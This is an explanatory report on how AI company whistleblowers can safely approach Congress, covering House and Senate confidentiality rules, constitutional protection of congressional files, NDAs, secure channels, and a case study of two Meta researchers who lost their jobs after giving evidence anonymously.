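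House caseworkers now have much more help handling reports properly than they did in 2019, because the House has since acquired an adviser, the Whistleblower Ombuds, and a written procedure. The Ombuds had not yet begun work when GAO did its interviews. In 2025, its training reached more than half of House offices. The share of offices using its intake service rose from 20% in 2022, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *2022 Whistleblower Ombuds Annual Report*, to 46% in 2025.

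This addresses only part of Orr's complaint. More than half of House offices did not use the intake service in 2025, and few of the staff who answered that year's survey said their office had strengthened its procedures. Senate offices have nothing comparable. Some variation would remain even if every office adopted the template, because each office adds its own priorities to it.

Politics also affects which offices whistleblowers trust. Goodman and his colleagues interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials or their lawyers, and found that some whistleblowers did not trust Grassley with information that might harm the Trump administration. Grassley said that whistleblowers call him no matter who is in the White House, and Tom Devine, who doesn't always agree with him, said nobody else came close to Grassley's impact. These accounts could all be right, because an office can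 be excellent for some sources and a poor choice for others.

GAO could repeat its study to find out how much treatment still varies. It would need to compare offices' written procedures with the template and ask each office how many reports it received last year, how many it vetted and how long it took to reply. It should include sources from private companies this time. Until someone does this, an engineer can ask any office, before telling it anything important, whether it has a written procedure for whistleblowers and who would read her report.

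## Confidentiality rules and secure communication

A House member or aide who publicly names a whistleblower may breach Clause 21 of the House's code of conduct, but the clause probably doesn't protect most AI company employees. The Senate appears to have no equivalent rule. In practice, a source's confidentiality depends mostly on how carefully staff handle her report, which tools they use, and which details they leave out of anything they publish.

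### What Clause 21 forbids

The House adopted the clause in January 2021. The National Whistleblower Center's *Newly-passed House Resolution 8 protects whistleblowers* (2021) describes it as a response to members who had retaliated against people with complaints about the first Trump administration.

Clause 21 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Code of Official Conduct* binds every House member, officer and employee. Employees are people paid through the House's Chief Administrative Officer. The code treats consultants as employees for seven of its clauses, but not for Clause 21, so the clause would not bind a machine-learning specialist hired on contract by a committee to read an engineer's test logs. It may not bind a fellow paid by an outside programme either. These are the people a committee would most likely bring in for a technical AI case, so the engineer should ask whether they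 have signed a confidentiality agreement.

The clause forbids these people to "knowingly and willfully disclose publicly" a whistleblower's identity or personally identifiable information about her. A caseworker who carelessly forwards an email to the wrong address has probably not breached it. Because of the word "publicly", the clause probably also would not apply to an aide who privately told a company's lobbyist who had complained, even though this could harm the source as much as a press release.

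The law the whistleblower reported under also matters. The clause lists the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which mainly cover people who work for the government. It also includes any other federal law that gives people a right to make "protected disclosures to Congress". Private-sector employees can qualify only through this last category.

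Under two of the three exceptions, House members and staff may name a whistleblower who has given express written consent or has already voluntarily made her identity public. If her employer or a newspaper exposes her, the disclosure is not voluntary, and House members still may not confirm her name.

The third exception lets a committee chair identify the whistleblower if two-thirds of the committee's members vote that this is in the public interest. Ranking members and ordinary member offices cannot use it. Democrats will hold about 59% of House seats from January, and most committees roughly follow that split, so a chair would usually need some Republican votes. The committee should warn the whistleblower before the vote if possible and explain its reasons in writing, but it need not warn her if doing so would jeopardise a related investigation.

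The clause doesn't stop an office from investigating her allegation, or from publishing the substance of what she said if it doesn't identify her.

### Whether Clause 21 covers an AI company employee

For an AI company employee, the outcome depends on whether a federal law protects her particular disclosure to Congress. A law that protects only reports to a regulator would not be enough, and neither would a state law such as California's SB 53. The table applies this reading to some likely cases.

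| What she reports to a House office | Federal law that may protect the report | Does Clause 21 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Her listed company misled investors about safety tests | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Probably |
| A model her company supplies to the government poses a substantial and specific danger | Law protecting contractors' employees | Probably, if the danger relates to the contract |
| Her company lawfully released a model after cutting tests short | None apparent | Probably not |
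| The same release, if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had passed | That Act, which names Congress as a recipient | Probably |

Besides restraining employers, the pending AI bill would therefore bring many AI safety reports under the House's confidentiality rule, without the House having to amend the rule.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds tells staff that the code has requirements for working with whistleblowers "from the public and private sectors". This is consistent with the reading above, because federal laws protect some private-sector employees. The same guidance describes Clause 21 as covering someone who has "engaged in protected whistleblowing with Congress", and the office's online summary for House offices uses the same words. The National Whistleblower Center reads the clause more narrowly, as protecting a "federal whistleblower". The clause's text supports the Ombuds's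 reading, since it refers to "individuals" and doesn't require them to work for the government. House leaders' first proposal, in November 2020, would have covered only laws that protect federal whistleblowers, but the House adopted the broader wording.

Few caseworkers could settle such a question by phone. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* (2022), which House offices can adopt as their own, calls coverage "a matter of law and fact" and tells offices to interpret the law liberally and treat doubtful cases as protected. An office with this policy could therefore protect an engineer even if her report falls outside every whistleblower law, which is a good reason to ask whether the office has adopted it. The policy is also stricter than the clause, because staff need the source's written consent to share her information with anyone outside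 the office, publicly or privately. The exceptions are confidential consultations with House support offices, such as the Ombuds and the House's lawyers.

House information security policy provides another protection, which doesn't depend on whistleblower law. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Information Security* (2021) explains that the policy treats information about an identifiable person as sensitive if she provided it in confidence or with restrictions on its use. Staff must then give it extra protection. An AI company employee should therefore write at the top of her first message that she is providing the information in confidence. This gives the office receiving it a reason to protect her even if Clause 21 does not apply.

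### Clause 20 and enforcement

Clause 20, which the House adopted at the same time, forbids members and staff to retaliate against anyone for giving truthful information to the House Ethics Committee, law enforcement, or two offices that deal with members' conduct and congressional workplaces. They also may not try to stop anyone from doing so. The clause protects "any individual", including an AI company employee. However, it does not cover a report to an oversight committee about an AI model. It would help an engineer if, say, a member friendly to her employer tried to punish her for talking to the FBI, but it does not restrain the employer.

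The House enforces both clauses itself. Anyone can send a complaint to the House Committee on Ethics, but the committee has jurisdiction only over current members, officers and employees. An aide who exposed a source and then left the House could be outside that jurisdiction. The committee can recommend action to the full House, according to the House's guide to its own practice. The National Whistleblower Center lists the possible penalties as expulsion, censure, reprimand and a fine.

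There appears to be no public record of the House disciplining anyone under either clause. That could mean members and staff have obeyed them, sources have not complained, or breaches are hard to prove. Neither clause gives a source compensation or her job back. The clauses will lapse with the rest of the House rules in January 2027 unless the new House readopts them, as its two predecessors did.

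### What the Senate protects

Clause 21 binds only the House. The Senate's closest equivalent is Rule XXIX, which allows the Senate to expel a senator or dismiss an employee for disclosing its secret or confidential business, including that of committees and individual offices. An aide who leaked a confidential interview with an engineer could lose their job under this rule.

But the rule protects the Senate's business, and it helps a source only if an office treats her report as confidential. It does not require her consent to disclosure, and a chair can name her without a two-thirds vote. Her protection therefore depends on a promise from the office, such as the one on Senate Commerce's whistleblower page. A source should get that promise in writing and ask whether it covers the office's private conversations with her employer as well as publication.

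### How the Constitution shields congressional files

An employer that suspects a leak may try to find the source by going to court to demand the documents that Congress received. Congress can usually refuse under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either chamber. Courts have extended this protection to other legislative acts, including investigations, and to the aides who carry them out.

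The leading case on leaked company documents involved Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm who had copied confidential papers belonging to the firm's client, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The firm sued him in 1993, and a court ordered him to surrender the papers and stop disclosing what he had learned. Some of the papers nevertheless reached a House subcommittee that was investigating whether tobacco companies manipulated nicotine levels. The company then subpoenaed the papers from the subcommittee's chairman, Henry Waxman, and another member, Ron Wyden, who now co-leads the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus.

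The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the congressmen. In *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, Judge Silberman (1995) wrote that a litigant cannot force Congress to hand over documents, just as it cannot sue a member for a legislative act. Brown & Williamson argued that it only wanted to copy its own papers, which would cause little disruption. The court replied that the degree of disruption didn't matter, and that knowing what Congress was looking at would give clues about what Congress might do next.

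The D.C. Circuit (2024) kept to this approach when it held that the clause also barred a plaintiff from forcing the release of a Senate committee's report on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. If an AI company sued a former engineer and demanded a committee's copy of her logs, that court would probably reject the demand too.

### Where the shield ends

The ruling protected Congress but not Williams, who still faced the law firm's suit and the order forbidding him to disclose anything. When the congressmen argued that disclosure would discourage future sources, Silberman answered that nobody could seriously want to encourage Americans to steal documents for Congress. He also suggested that a member who knowingly received stolen property might face prosecution. The court left open whether the rightful owner of stolen papers could get them back.

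A later case suggests that an owner would struggle to get documents back from Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause*, the chief executive of an advertising website asked the D.C. Circuit to make the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations return or destroy some of his documents, and the court refused. He had produced those documents under a subpoena, however, so the case did not settle whether Congress can keep stolen ones.

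Criminal investigators have more power than a company to find out who gave documents to Congress. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed a grand jury to ask an aide to Senator Mike Gravel where the senator had got the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Silberman thought this ruling might not apply to a private lawsuit. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, however, so an AI company that could not identify a source by suing might learn who it was by persuading prosecutors to investigate.

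The courts also disagree about documents in criminal cases. In the D.C. Circuit, Congress can withhold legislative documents from investigators. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Third and Ninth Circuits let investigators see such documents and only forbid their use as evidence. The main cases concerned members who were under investigation, so it is unclear how much the Third and Ninth Circuits' rule would help prosecutors looking for a source. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, so a grand jury in San Francisco could be a greater threat to an engineer's anonymity than one in Washington.

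Committee offices also have a stronger claim to protection under the Speech or Debate Clause than member offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Speech or Debate Clause Protections for Informal Member Oversight and Investigations* (2022) concludes that the clause almost certainly covers an authorised committee investigation, but that courts differ on inquiries a member makes alone. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit gave no protection to a senator's aide who had met members of the public to gather information, according to Co-Equal's *Congressional Immunity*. An engineer's meeting with a member's staff would be very similar. In a 2023 dispute over messages on Representative Scott Perry's phone, the D.C. Circuit found much of his informal fact-finding unprotected, but not necessarily all of it, Courthouse News reported.

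This is a strong reason to take sensitive evidence to a committee, even if the first conversation is with a local representative. A member office can strengthen its claim to the clause's protection by recording which bill or investigation the information is for. The Ombuds advises House offices to use sensitive material only in ways that the clause protects. A member who repeats an engineer's allegation about a named manager at a hearing is safe from a libel suit, but the manager can sue if the member repeats it in a press release. The engineer could become a witness in that suit.

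The Speech or Debate Clause can work against a source. When a House committee named schoolchildren in a report on Washington's public schools, the Supreme Court said it had no authority to overrule the committee's judgment that the names belonged there. If a member named a whistleblower at a hearing, she would probably lose a lawsuit against him, and her only recourse might be a complaint to the Ethics Committee.

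### Non-disclosure agreements and trade secrets

Congressional staff can generally accept trade secrets, even from someone who has no right to disclose them. The Ombuds tells House offices that nothing restricts Congress's ability to "receive, possess, and use" such material, though the whistleblower may face restrictions. A committee lawyer could therefore correctly tell an engineer that the committee may read her company's training records, but she could still be sued for sending them.

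Non-disclosure agreements that federal agencies and contractors draw up must tell employees that their right to report to Congress takes precedence over the agreement. The Ombuds says most modern private-sector whistleblower laws have similar requirements, but warns that these rights "are not universal". An engineer at an AI company with no government contract may have signed an agreement with no exception for reports to Congress, and there may be no whistleblower law that overrides it.

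The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the disclosure is made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A warning about a dangerous but lawful practice would not qualify. If an engineer mentions a "trade secret" or an "NDA", the caseworker should therefore stop her before she describes any document's contents and suggest that she see a lawyer first.

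### Encrypted messages and forms

The Senate approved Signal for its staff in 2017, according to a letter by Wyden (MacRumors, 2017). The House approved it in early 2025, according to the *2025 Whistleblower Ombuds Annual Report* (Devine, Jones and colleagues), and members and staff have since been able to install it on their House devices. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. It cannot protect a message from someone who has either person's phone, so a source should not install it on a phone that her employer manages.

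An engineer should not expect House staff to use WhatsApp. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the House banned it from staff devices in June 2025 over concerns about how it protects data. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, strongly disagreed, pointing out that the app encrypts messages end to end by default. The House listed Signal, Wickr, iMessage, FaceTime and Microsoft Teams as acceptable alternatives.

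House offices can also use two encrypted web forms, which the Ombuds office helped to introduce in 2025. The member office form sends a report from the member's website directly to the database where the office keeps its correspondence. The committee form uses Microsoft software to send a report from the source's browser to the committee's Office 365 account. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* comes with a description of both forms and says the House's cybersecurity office found no security concerns with the committee form.

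Either form is safer than email, but encryption does not limit who inside the office can open the report. A member's correspondence database holds letters from thousands of constituents, and many staff may need to use it every day. Unless the office restricts access to whistleblower reports, an intern could read the engineer's account. It is also unclear how many offices have installed the forms. The House intranet page that explains the new tools had just over 500 visits between May and December 2025, about one for each House office.

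### Official accounts, restricted access and lawyers

House staff should handle whistleblower material only on official equipment and accounts. If an engineer has put files in her own Dropbox folder, for instance, the Ombuds advises staff to send her a link to upload them to the office's House Dropbox account rather than download them from her folder. If a company or prosecutor then subpoenas the provider, the House's lawyers will learn of it and can contest it.

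Private accounts carry a risk of government search. In one of the Third Circuit cases, the government served Google with a warrant to search a congressman's email, and the court rejected his argument that the Speech or Debate Clause barred the search.

Since March 2021 the House has blocked USB storage devices on its computers, with few exceptions, so an engineer who mails a memory stick may find that nobody can open it. Paper is still an option. The Ombuds suggests meeting in person or using the mail when a source wants extra protection, and keeping paper records in a locked room or cabinet.

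Under the sample policy, only staff with a need to know may see a source's information, and contractors must sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing it. That would partly close the gap that Clause 21 leaves for consultants. The source may check what the office plans to share and object to any use of her information. The Ombuds' 2021 guidance also gave her the right to request its deletion, but the 2022 policy omits that right. An engineer who might change her mind should ask about deletion before she sends anything.

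The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) recommends communicating through the source's lawyer whenever possible, so that attorney-client privilege applies. The privilege protects what the source tells the lawyer in confidence, but it may not protect what the lawyer passes on to Congress. Even so, a lawyer can discuss the case with staff before naming the client, and the congressional office and the source will exchange fewer messages that someone could find. The Ombuds suggests that a nonprofit could also act as an intermediary.

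### Why the facts can identify the source

Encryption and locked cabinets don't protect a whistleblower if the office publishes a fact that only a few people knew. The Ombuds warns staff that for many whistleblowers, "facts are their signature". It links this warning to Clause 21, which covers personally identifiable information as well as names. If the clause covered an engineer, a member who knowingly published a detail that identified her could therefore breach it without naming her.

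The danger of exposing a source is acute at AI companies. Suppose a model scores 37% on an internal test of whether it would help someone make a weapon, and the team later reruns the test and reports a lower figure. If a senator quotes "37%" in a letter, the company can tell which version of the results the source saw and check who opened that file. Two anonymous sources at Meta, who worked with Grassley's office, lost their jobs after information in a public letter helped the company identify them.

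Congressional staff cannot see a company's access records, so the engineer should tell them roughly how many colleagues know each fact. Staff can then quote the widely known facts and use the others only to decide what to ask. Before sharing a file with anyone, staff should also remove metadata such as the author's name or edit history.

The office should also be careful about requesting records on a whistleblower's behalf. To obtain her file from a federal agency, staff may need her to sign a privacy release, which gives the agency her name. The sample policy warns that the release makes exposure much more likely and recommends looking for the information elsewhere.

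Even an office that does all this should not promise secrecy. The sample policy has a script for staff to say that they will do everything in their power to protect the source, but that "there can be no guarantee of confidentiality". The Ombuds cites surveillance technology and the limits of the law. An employer may have recorded a source's activity on its systems long before she contacted Congress.

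The script also suggests that a source camouflage her "digital footprint or unique facts" and plan what she will do if someone exposes her. An engineer can camouflage a fact by leaving out an exact figure or giving a range, but if she changes a date to mislead her employer, staff may conclude that her account is unreliable. It is safer to give staff the exact facts in private and agree in writing on which ones they may use.

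In the script, staff also tell sources that offices are "generally prohibited" from publicly disclosing a source's identity without written consent. Clause 21 may not cover an AI company employee, so she should ask the office to confirm in writing that it will treat her as covered.

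## How two anonymous sources at Meta lost their jobs

Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, two researchers at Meta, gave evidence to Congress under pseudonyms in 2025 and went on helping Senate staff in secret. Meta dismissed DeFriez in January 2026 and Sevedge in May. Their lawyers say Meta could identify them, partly from material they had given to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and dismissed them for helping Congress. Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation.

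Most of this account comes from the men's lawyers, who set it out in a letter of 1 July 2026 to Grassley and Dick Durbin, the committee's chair and ranking member. Grassley (2026) attached their letter to his own letter to Meta three weeks later. No court appears to have tested the lawyers' account.

### From the disclosure to the dismissals

Both men joined Meta in 2022 as user experience researchers, who study how people use a product. DeFriez worked mainly on virtual reality (VR) and Sevedge on wearable devices. According to the lawyers, both repeatedly raised concerns about children's safety, and managers told them to avoid research that could make Meta liable under children's privacy law.

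On 14 May 2025 the two men and four former employees sent Congress a disclosure containing declarations and many internal documents. They also filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers* (2025) by Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm that represents the group. In the disclosure, Jason Sattizahn was "Alpha", Cayce Savage was "Beta", DeFriez was "Charlie" and Sevedge was "Delta".

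The Washington Post made the allegations public on 8 September in *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025). Sattizahn and Savage, who had both left Meta, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee the next day, and the other four stayed anonymous. Savage told senators she feared her testimony would put former colleagues at risk, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026).

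DeFriez shared the *Post* article on Meta's internal employee platform, and the human resources department quickly deleted his post. When he complained, his manager told him that the department had apparently been monitoring him for seven months. The stress aggravated a chronic illness and he went on medical leave. When he came back in early January, his manager told him not to do any more work. Meta gave him notice on 13 January, effective 20 March.

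Sevedge lost his job on 20 May, the day he was due to travel for a research project. The lawyers say that his supervisor didn't know in advance, that both men had excellent performance reviews, and that each was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time. Both had continued to give information to Senate staff, including Grassley's, before a hearing on social media and children planned for June 2026.

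### How Meta could have identified them

The lawyers describe several ways Meta could have learned the men's names. The table shows who controlled each one and what the House guidance would have recommended to congressional staff. That guidance doesn't bind the Senate.

| Possible route | Who controlled it | House guidance for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations describing the men's roles and internal complaints | Their lawyers, then the committee | Let the source review anything before publication; treat identifying facts like a name |
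| Quotations from a message sent to DeFriez | The Washington Post | None, since it covers only congressional staff |
| An original document sent to Meta for comment | The Washington Post | None |
| Titles of documents given to the committee | Unclear | Get consent before sharing anything that could identify the source |
| Documents that the committee mentioned in its inquiries to Meta | The committee | Get consent and let the source check the text |
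| Meta's records of who opened each file | Meta | Suggest that the source plan for his "digital footprint" |
| Watermarks that identify an employee | Meta, though others could withhold the file | Take documents only when the office needs them |

### What committee staff controlled

The lawyers say the committee published the two men's declarations, which described their roles and their history of raising concerns inside Meta. However, the official hearing record lists neither declaration, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing, *Hidden Harms* (2025), offers only the testimony and written answers of the two named witnesses. The committee may have released the declarations in some other way.

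A later declaration by Sattizahn did appear with the hearing record, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Hidden Harms* (2026). The redacted declaration omits the name of a researcher on Instagram's youth team but says that this person helped develop a study of users' ages that began in July 2022. Anyone at Meta with access to the project's files could probably identify the researcher.

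The committee's leaders also gave Meta clues in a letter. On 16 September 2025, ten senators, including Grassley and Durbin, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask for the company's research on harm to young people (U.S. Senate, 2025). The letter did not give the titles of the whistleblowers' documents, but it described what some of the documents contained, and its footnotes linked numbered exhibits to each pseudonym. Meta could learn from it that Delta had supplied evidence of a survey, from as early as December 2023, about parents' concerns over children and generative AI.

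Meta could then have looked up who had opened the survey. Hundreds of people may have done so, but far fewer employees would have opened all three exhibits that the senators cited from Delta, or all six from Charlie. The pseudonyms made such a search easier, because Meta could use them to tell which documents had come from the same person.

One footnote may have exposed DeFriez more directly. The senators wrote that Meta's legal staff had cited "regulatory concerns", and the footnote gave Charlie's exhibit 34 and a paragraph of Alpha's declaration as sources. A week earlier, the *Post* had quoted the same phrase from a 2023 exchange between a Meta lawyer and a researcher. If exhibit 34 was that exchange, Meta could have identified Charlie from its own copy of it.

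The senators made broad requests, such as for "all research" on children under 13, which made it harder for Meta to tell which files they had already seen. The senators could have kept this protection by leaving the exhibit numbers and pseudonyms out of the copy they sent to Meta. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quoted long passages from the letter without the footnotes, and the passages were just as persuasive. But it also linked to the full letter, where anyone could read the footnotes.

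It is unclear whether Senate staff asked the men or their lawyers to check the letter first, as the House template recommends. The lawyers don't accuse the committee of breaking a promise, but they were asking for its help and had little reason to criticise it.

### What lawyers and journalists controlled

According to the men's lawyers, the *Post* quoted word for word from an internal message sent to DeFriez personally in 2023. The lawyers say its reporters also gave Meta the original document when they asked for comment. Reporters have good reason to let a company respond to evidence against it, but removing DeFriez's name could not protect him if Meta could find the same message in its own systems.

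Senator Richard Blumenthal read several quotations from the *Post* article aloud at the hearing. This probably did little further harm, since Meta had already seen the article and at least one original document.

In their letter, the lawyers don't discuss their own part in what became public. They submitted the declarations, including the details about the men's roles. In its press release on the day of the *Post* article, Whistleblower Aid quoted a manager who had told one of the six to "swallow that ick" when the person felt uneasy about avoiding research on harm to children. The manager might well remember saying this, and to whom. Whistleblower Aid didn't say which of the six it was, so the person may have already gone public.

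Meta could also narrow its search to current employees who did research. The Washington Post had reported that two of the sources still worked at Meta, and Sattizahn had thanked "five past and current Meta employees, all researchers like me" in his opening statement to the subcommittee.

Communicating through a lawyer, as House guidance recommends, does not protect a source if the lawyer or a reporter then publishes a detail that only a few people know. In the Meta case, the lawyers, the *Post*, the senators and the public witnesses all released facts about the same small group. Each fact may have looked safe to whoever released it. A source's lawyer could reduce the risk by keeping a list of everything that has become public and checking each new release against it.

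### What only Meta controlled

The lawyers say Meta records which employees open which company files. They also say Meta can put a code on a document that shows who opened it and when, and that at least one document the men gave the committee had such a code. The code can expose a source only if the company sees a copy of the document. The lawyers don't say whether Meta ever saw the marked one.

They add that Meta could remotely switch on the cameras in employees' computers, but they don't say that it watched either man this way. They do say they "understand" that Meta identified the men from document titles, though they don't explain who told Meta what the titles were.

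Meta also tried to get the names from Sattizahn, according to the lawyers. It sent him questions about the sources' identities in November 2025, and a court upheld his objection to answering. In February 2026, it tried to have him confirm who Charlie and Delta were while cross-examining him in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. The jury later found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and awarded the state $375 million.

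The Speech or Debate Clause can keep a company from getting documents out of Congress, but it doesn't stop the company from questioning a source's former colleague. Anonymous sources who file a joint disclosure therefore depend on everyone in the group to keep their names secret, including under oath.

### Whether Meta dismissed them for talking to Congress

The strongest evidence of retaliation is the combination of good reviews, isolated dismissals and Meta's attempts to learn the sources' names. But the dates also allow other explanations. Meta questioned Sattizahn in court a month after giving DeFriez notice. It may have already identified DeFriez and wanted a witness to confirm it, or it may still not have known who Charlie was when it dismissed him.

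DeFriez had also attracted attention inside the company. If his manager told him about the monitoring in September 2025, it had begun around February, three months before the disclosure to Congress. The lawyers themselves say he was monitored because he had complained about censorship of employees' communications. He then shared the *Post* article with his colleagues. Meta could therefore have wanted him gone, or suspected him of being a source, even if it learned nothing from the Senate. There is less evidence about Sevedge, whom Meta dismissed a year after the disclosure.

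DeFriez's medical leave is another possible factor. In July 2026, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used AI to target people on medical or parental leave for mass layoffs (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Meta denied this and said that people had made the decisions (NewsRadio 1040 WHO, 2026, *Meta Employees Sue Alleging Discrimination In Firing*). It is unclear whether DeFriez or Sevedge lost his job in those layoffs. If they did, the reorganisation may have been genuine, although a company can use a genuine reorganisation to remove someone it suspects.

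It is also unclear whether Meta has publicly answered the lawyers' claims about the two dismissals, but it has defended its general policy on leaks. After Meta fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information, a spokesperson told Quartz that leaking was against company policy "no matter the intent". The spokesperson didn't mention lawful reports to Congress, so the statement doesn't settle how Meta treats them.

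Meta has answered the original allegations about child safety in more detail. Its spokesperson Dani Lever said they relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that she also said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and pointed to nearly 180 studies it had approved. Savage (2025) told the committee in her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, that Meta had not been truthful. Sattizahn (2025) called its responses "dishonest, at best" in his own answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. Even if the two witnesses are right about the research, that doesn't establish why Meta dismissed their colleagues.

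The case does not prove that a Senate office exposed either man, and it cannot show how often congressional sources lose their jobs. Stricter rules for Senate staff might not have protected DeFriez, since the document the *Post* gave Meta could have been enough to identify him. The senators' letter is better evidence of how Congress handles sources, because anyone can read it. In it, ten senators, including a co-chair of the Whistleblower Protection Caucus, told a company which documents had come from which anonymous source. A source should ask to see the footnotes of such a letter as well as the text.

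### Grassley's letters to Meta

Grassley (2025) had already written to Meta on 14 April 2025 about reports that it had tried to silence Sarah Wynn-Williams, a whistleblower and former executive. He asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities or Congress, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. Fifteen months later, he said Meta had still not fully answered. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley said in March 2026 that Meta had not fully answered the ten senators' letter of September 2025 either.

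Grassley wrote again on 22 July 2026, after DeFriez and Sevedge had decided to go public. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) includes his six questions. He asked whether Meta had a policy of retaliating against whistleblowers, whether it had ever fired anyone for disclosing information to Congress, and whether each of the men's allegations was accurate.

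Grassley did not ask directly how Meta learned the men's names, if it did. He could have asked whether anyone at the company had searched its records of who had accessed the documents that senators cited in September 2025. His request that Meta address every allegation should cover this, but a specific question would be harder to avoid. Senate staff would also learn from the answer whether their own letter had done any harm.

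Grassley asked Meta to reply by early August. It is unclear whether Meta replied, or whether senators raised the dismissals at the hearing on social media planned for 28 July. The lawyers had asked the committee to investigate before that hearing. The lawyers call the dismissals unlawful, but neither man appears to have sued. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help the two men, because Meta is a listed company and their group alleged that its leaders had lied to shareholders.

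Grassley's letters don't oblige Meta to produce anything. He could seek a subpoena for its access records while he still chairs the committee, but he would need Durbin's agreement or a committee vote before January.

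## How warnings from AI company employees have reached Congress

Most of the known warnings from AI company employees reached Congress through newspapers, open letters or posts on X. Apart from the Meta researchers, whose evidence was mainly about children's safety, only one group of insiders, from OpenAI, is known to have gone directly to a congressional office, and they complained about employment contracts.

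### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about agreements the company had asked staff to sign. According to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* by KKC, the whistleblowers' law firm, the agreements required employees to give up government whistleblower rewards and to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

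The whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July and gave Grassley's office a copy of the letter. His office then shared it with the Associated Press (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*) and Reuters (Shah, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*). The Washington Post was the first to report the story. It is unclear whether the whistleblowers had agreed to the publicity, but the publicity probably carried less risk than the senators' letter to Meta did. Many OpenAI employees had presumably signed similar agreements, so the company could learn little from the letter about who had complained.

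On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to regulators. The complaint suited his office well because it alleged a breach of existing rules, an agency was already responsible for enforcing them, and a lawyer could judge much of the evidence by reading a contract. Grassley had also campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade.

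KKC reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the agreements, but argues that employees are still afraid to speak. The firm also credits the complaint and a June 2024 open letter with prompting the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. KKC represents whistleblowers and supports the bill, so it has an interest in that account. It is unclear whether the SEC took any action against OpenAI.

### What lawmakers read in the press in 2024

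More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that they wanted more transparency and better whistleblower protection. In August, two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman about the company's treatment of whistleblowers. Their letter cited a *New York Times* article about insiders who had warned of a "reckless" race.

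Another warning reached the Senate through a newspaper. On 12 July 2024 the *Post* reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Ten days later, on 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the company for information about its safety commitments, as Whistleblowers Blog reported in *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

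The letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, asked whether employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's cybersecurity and how the company dealt with such concerns. The senators were relying on OpenAI to describe its own staff's warnings. A company spokesperson had already told the *Post* that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024)). If the senators had interviewed one of the testers, they could have compared the tester's account with OpenAI's.

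### A resignation on X

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He warned that AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before 2030. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity to leave. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two Anthropic researchers who were still at the company, publicly supported the warning.

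*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a temporary, bipartisan select committee on AI.

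Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction to Coxon's warning as broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. But Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon's warning did not prompt it.

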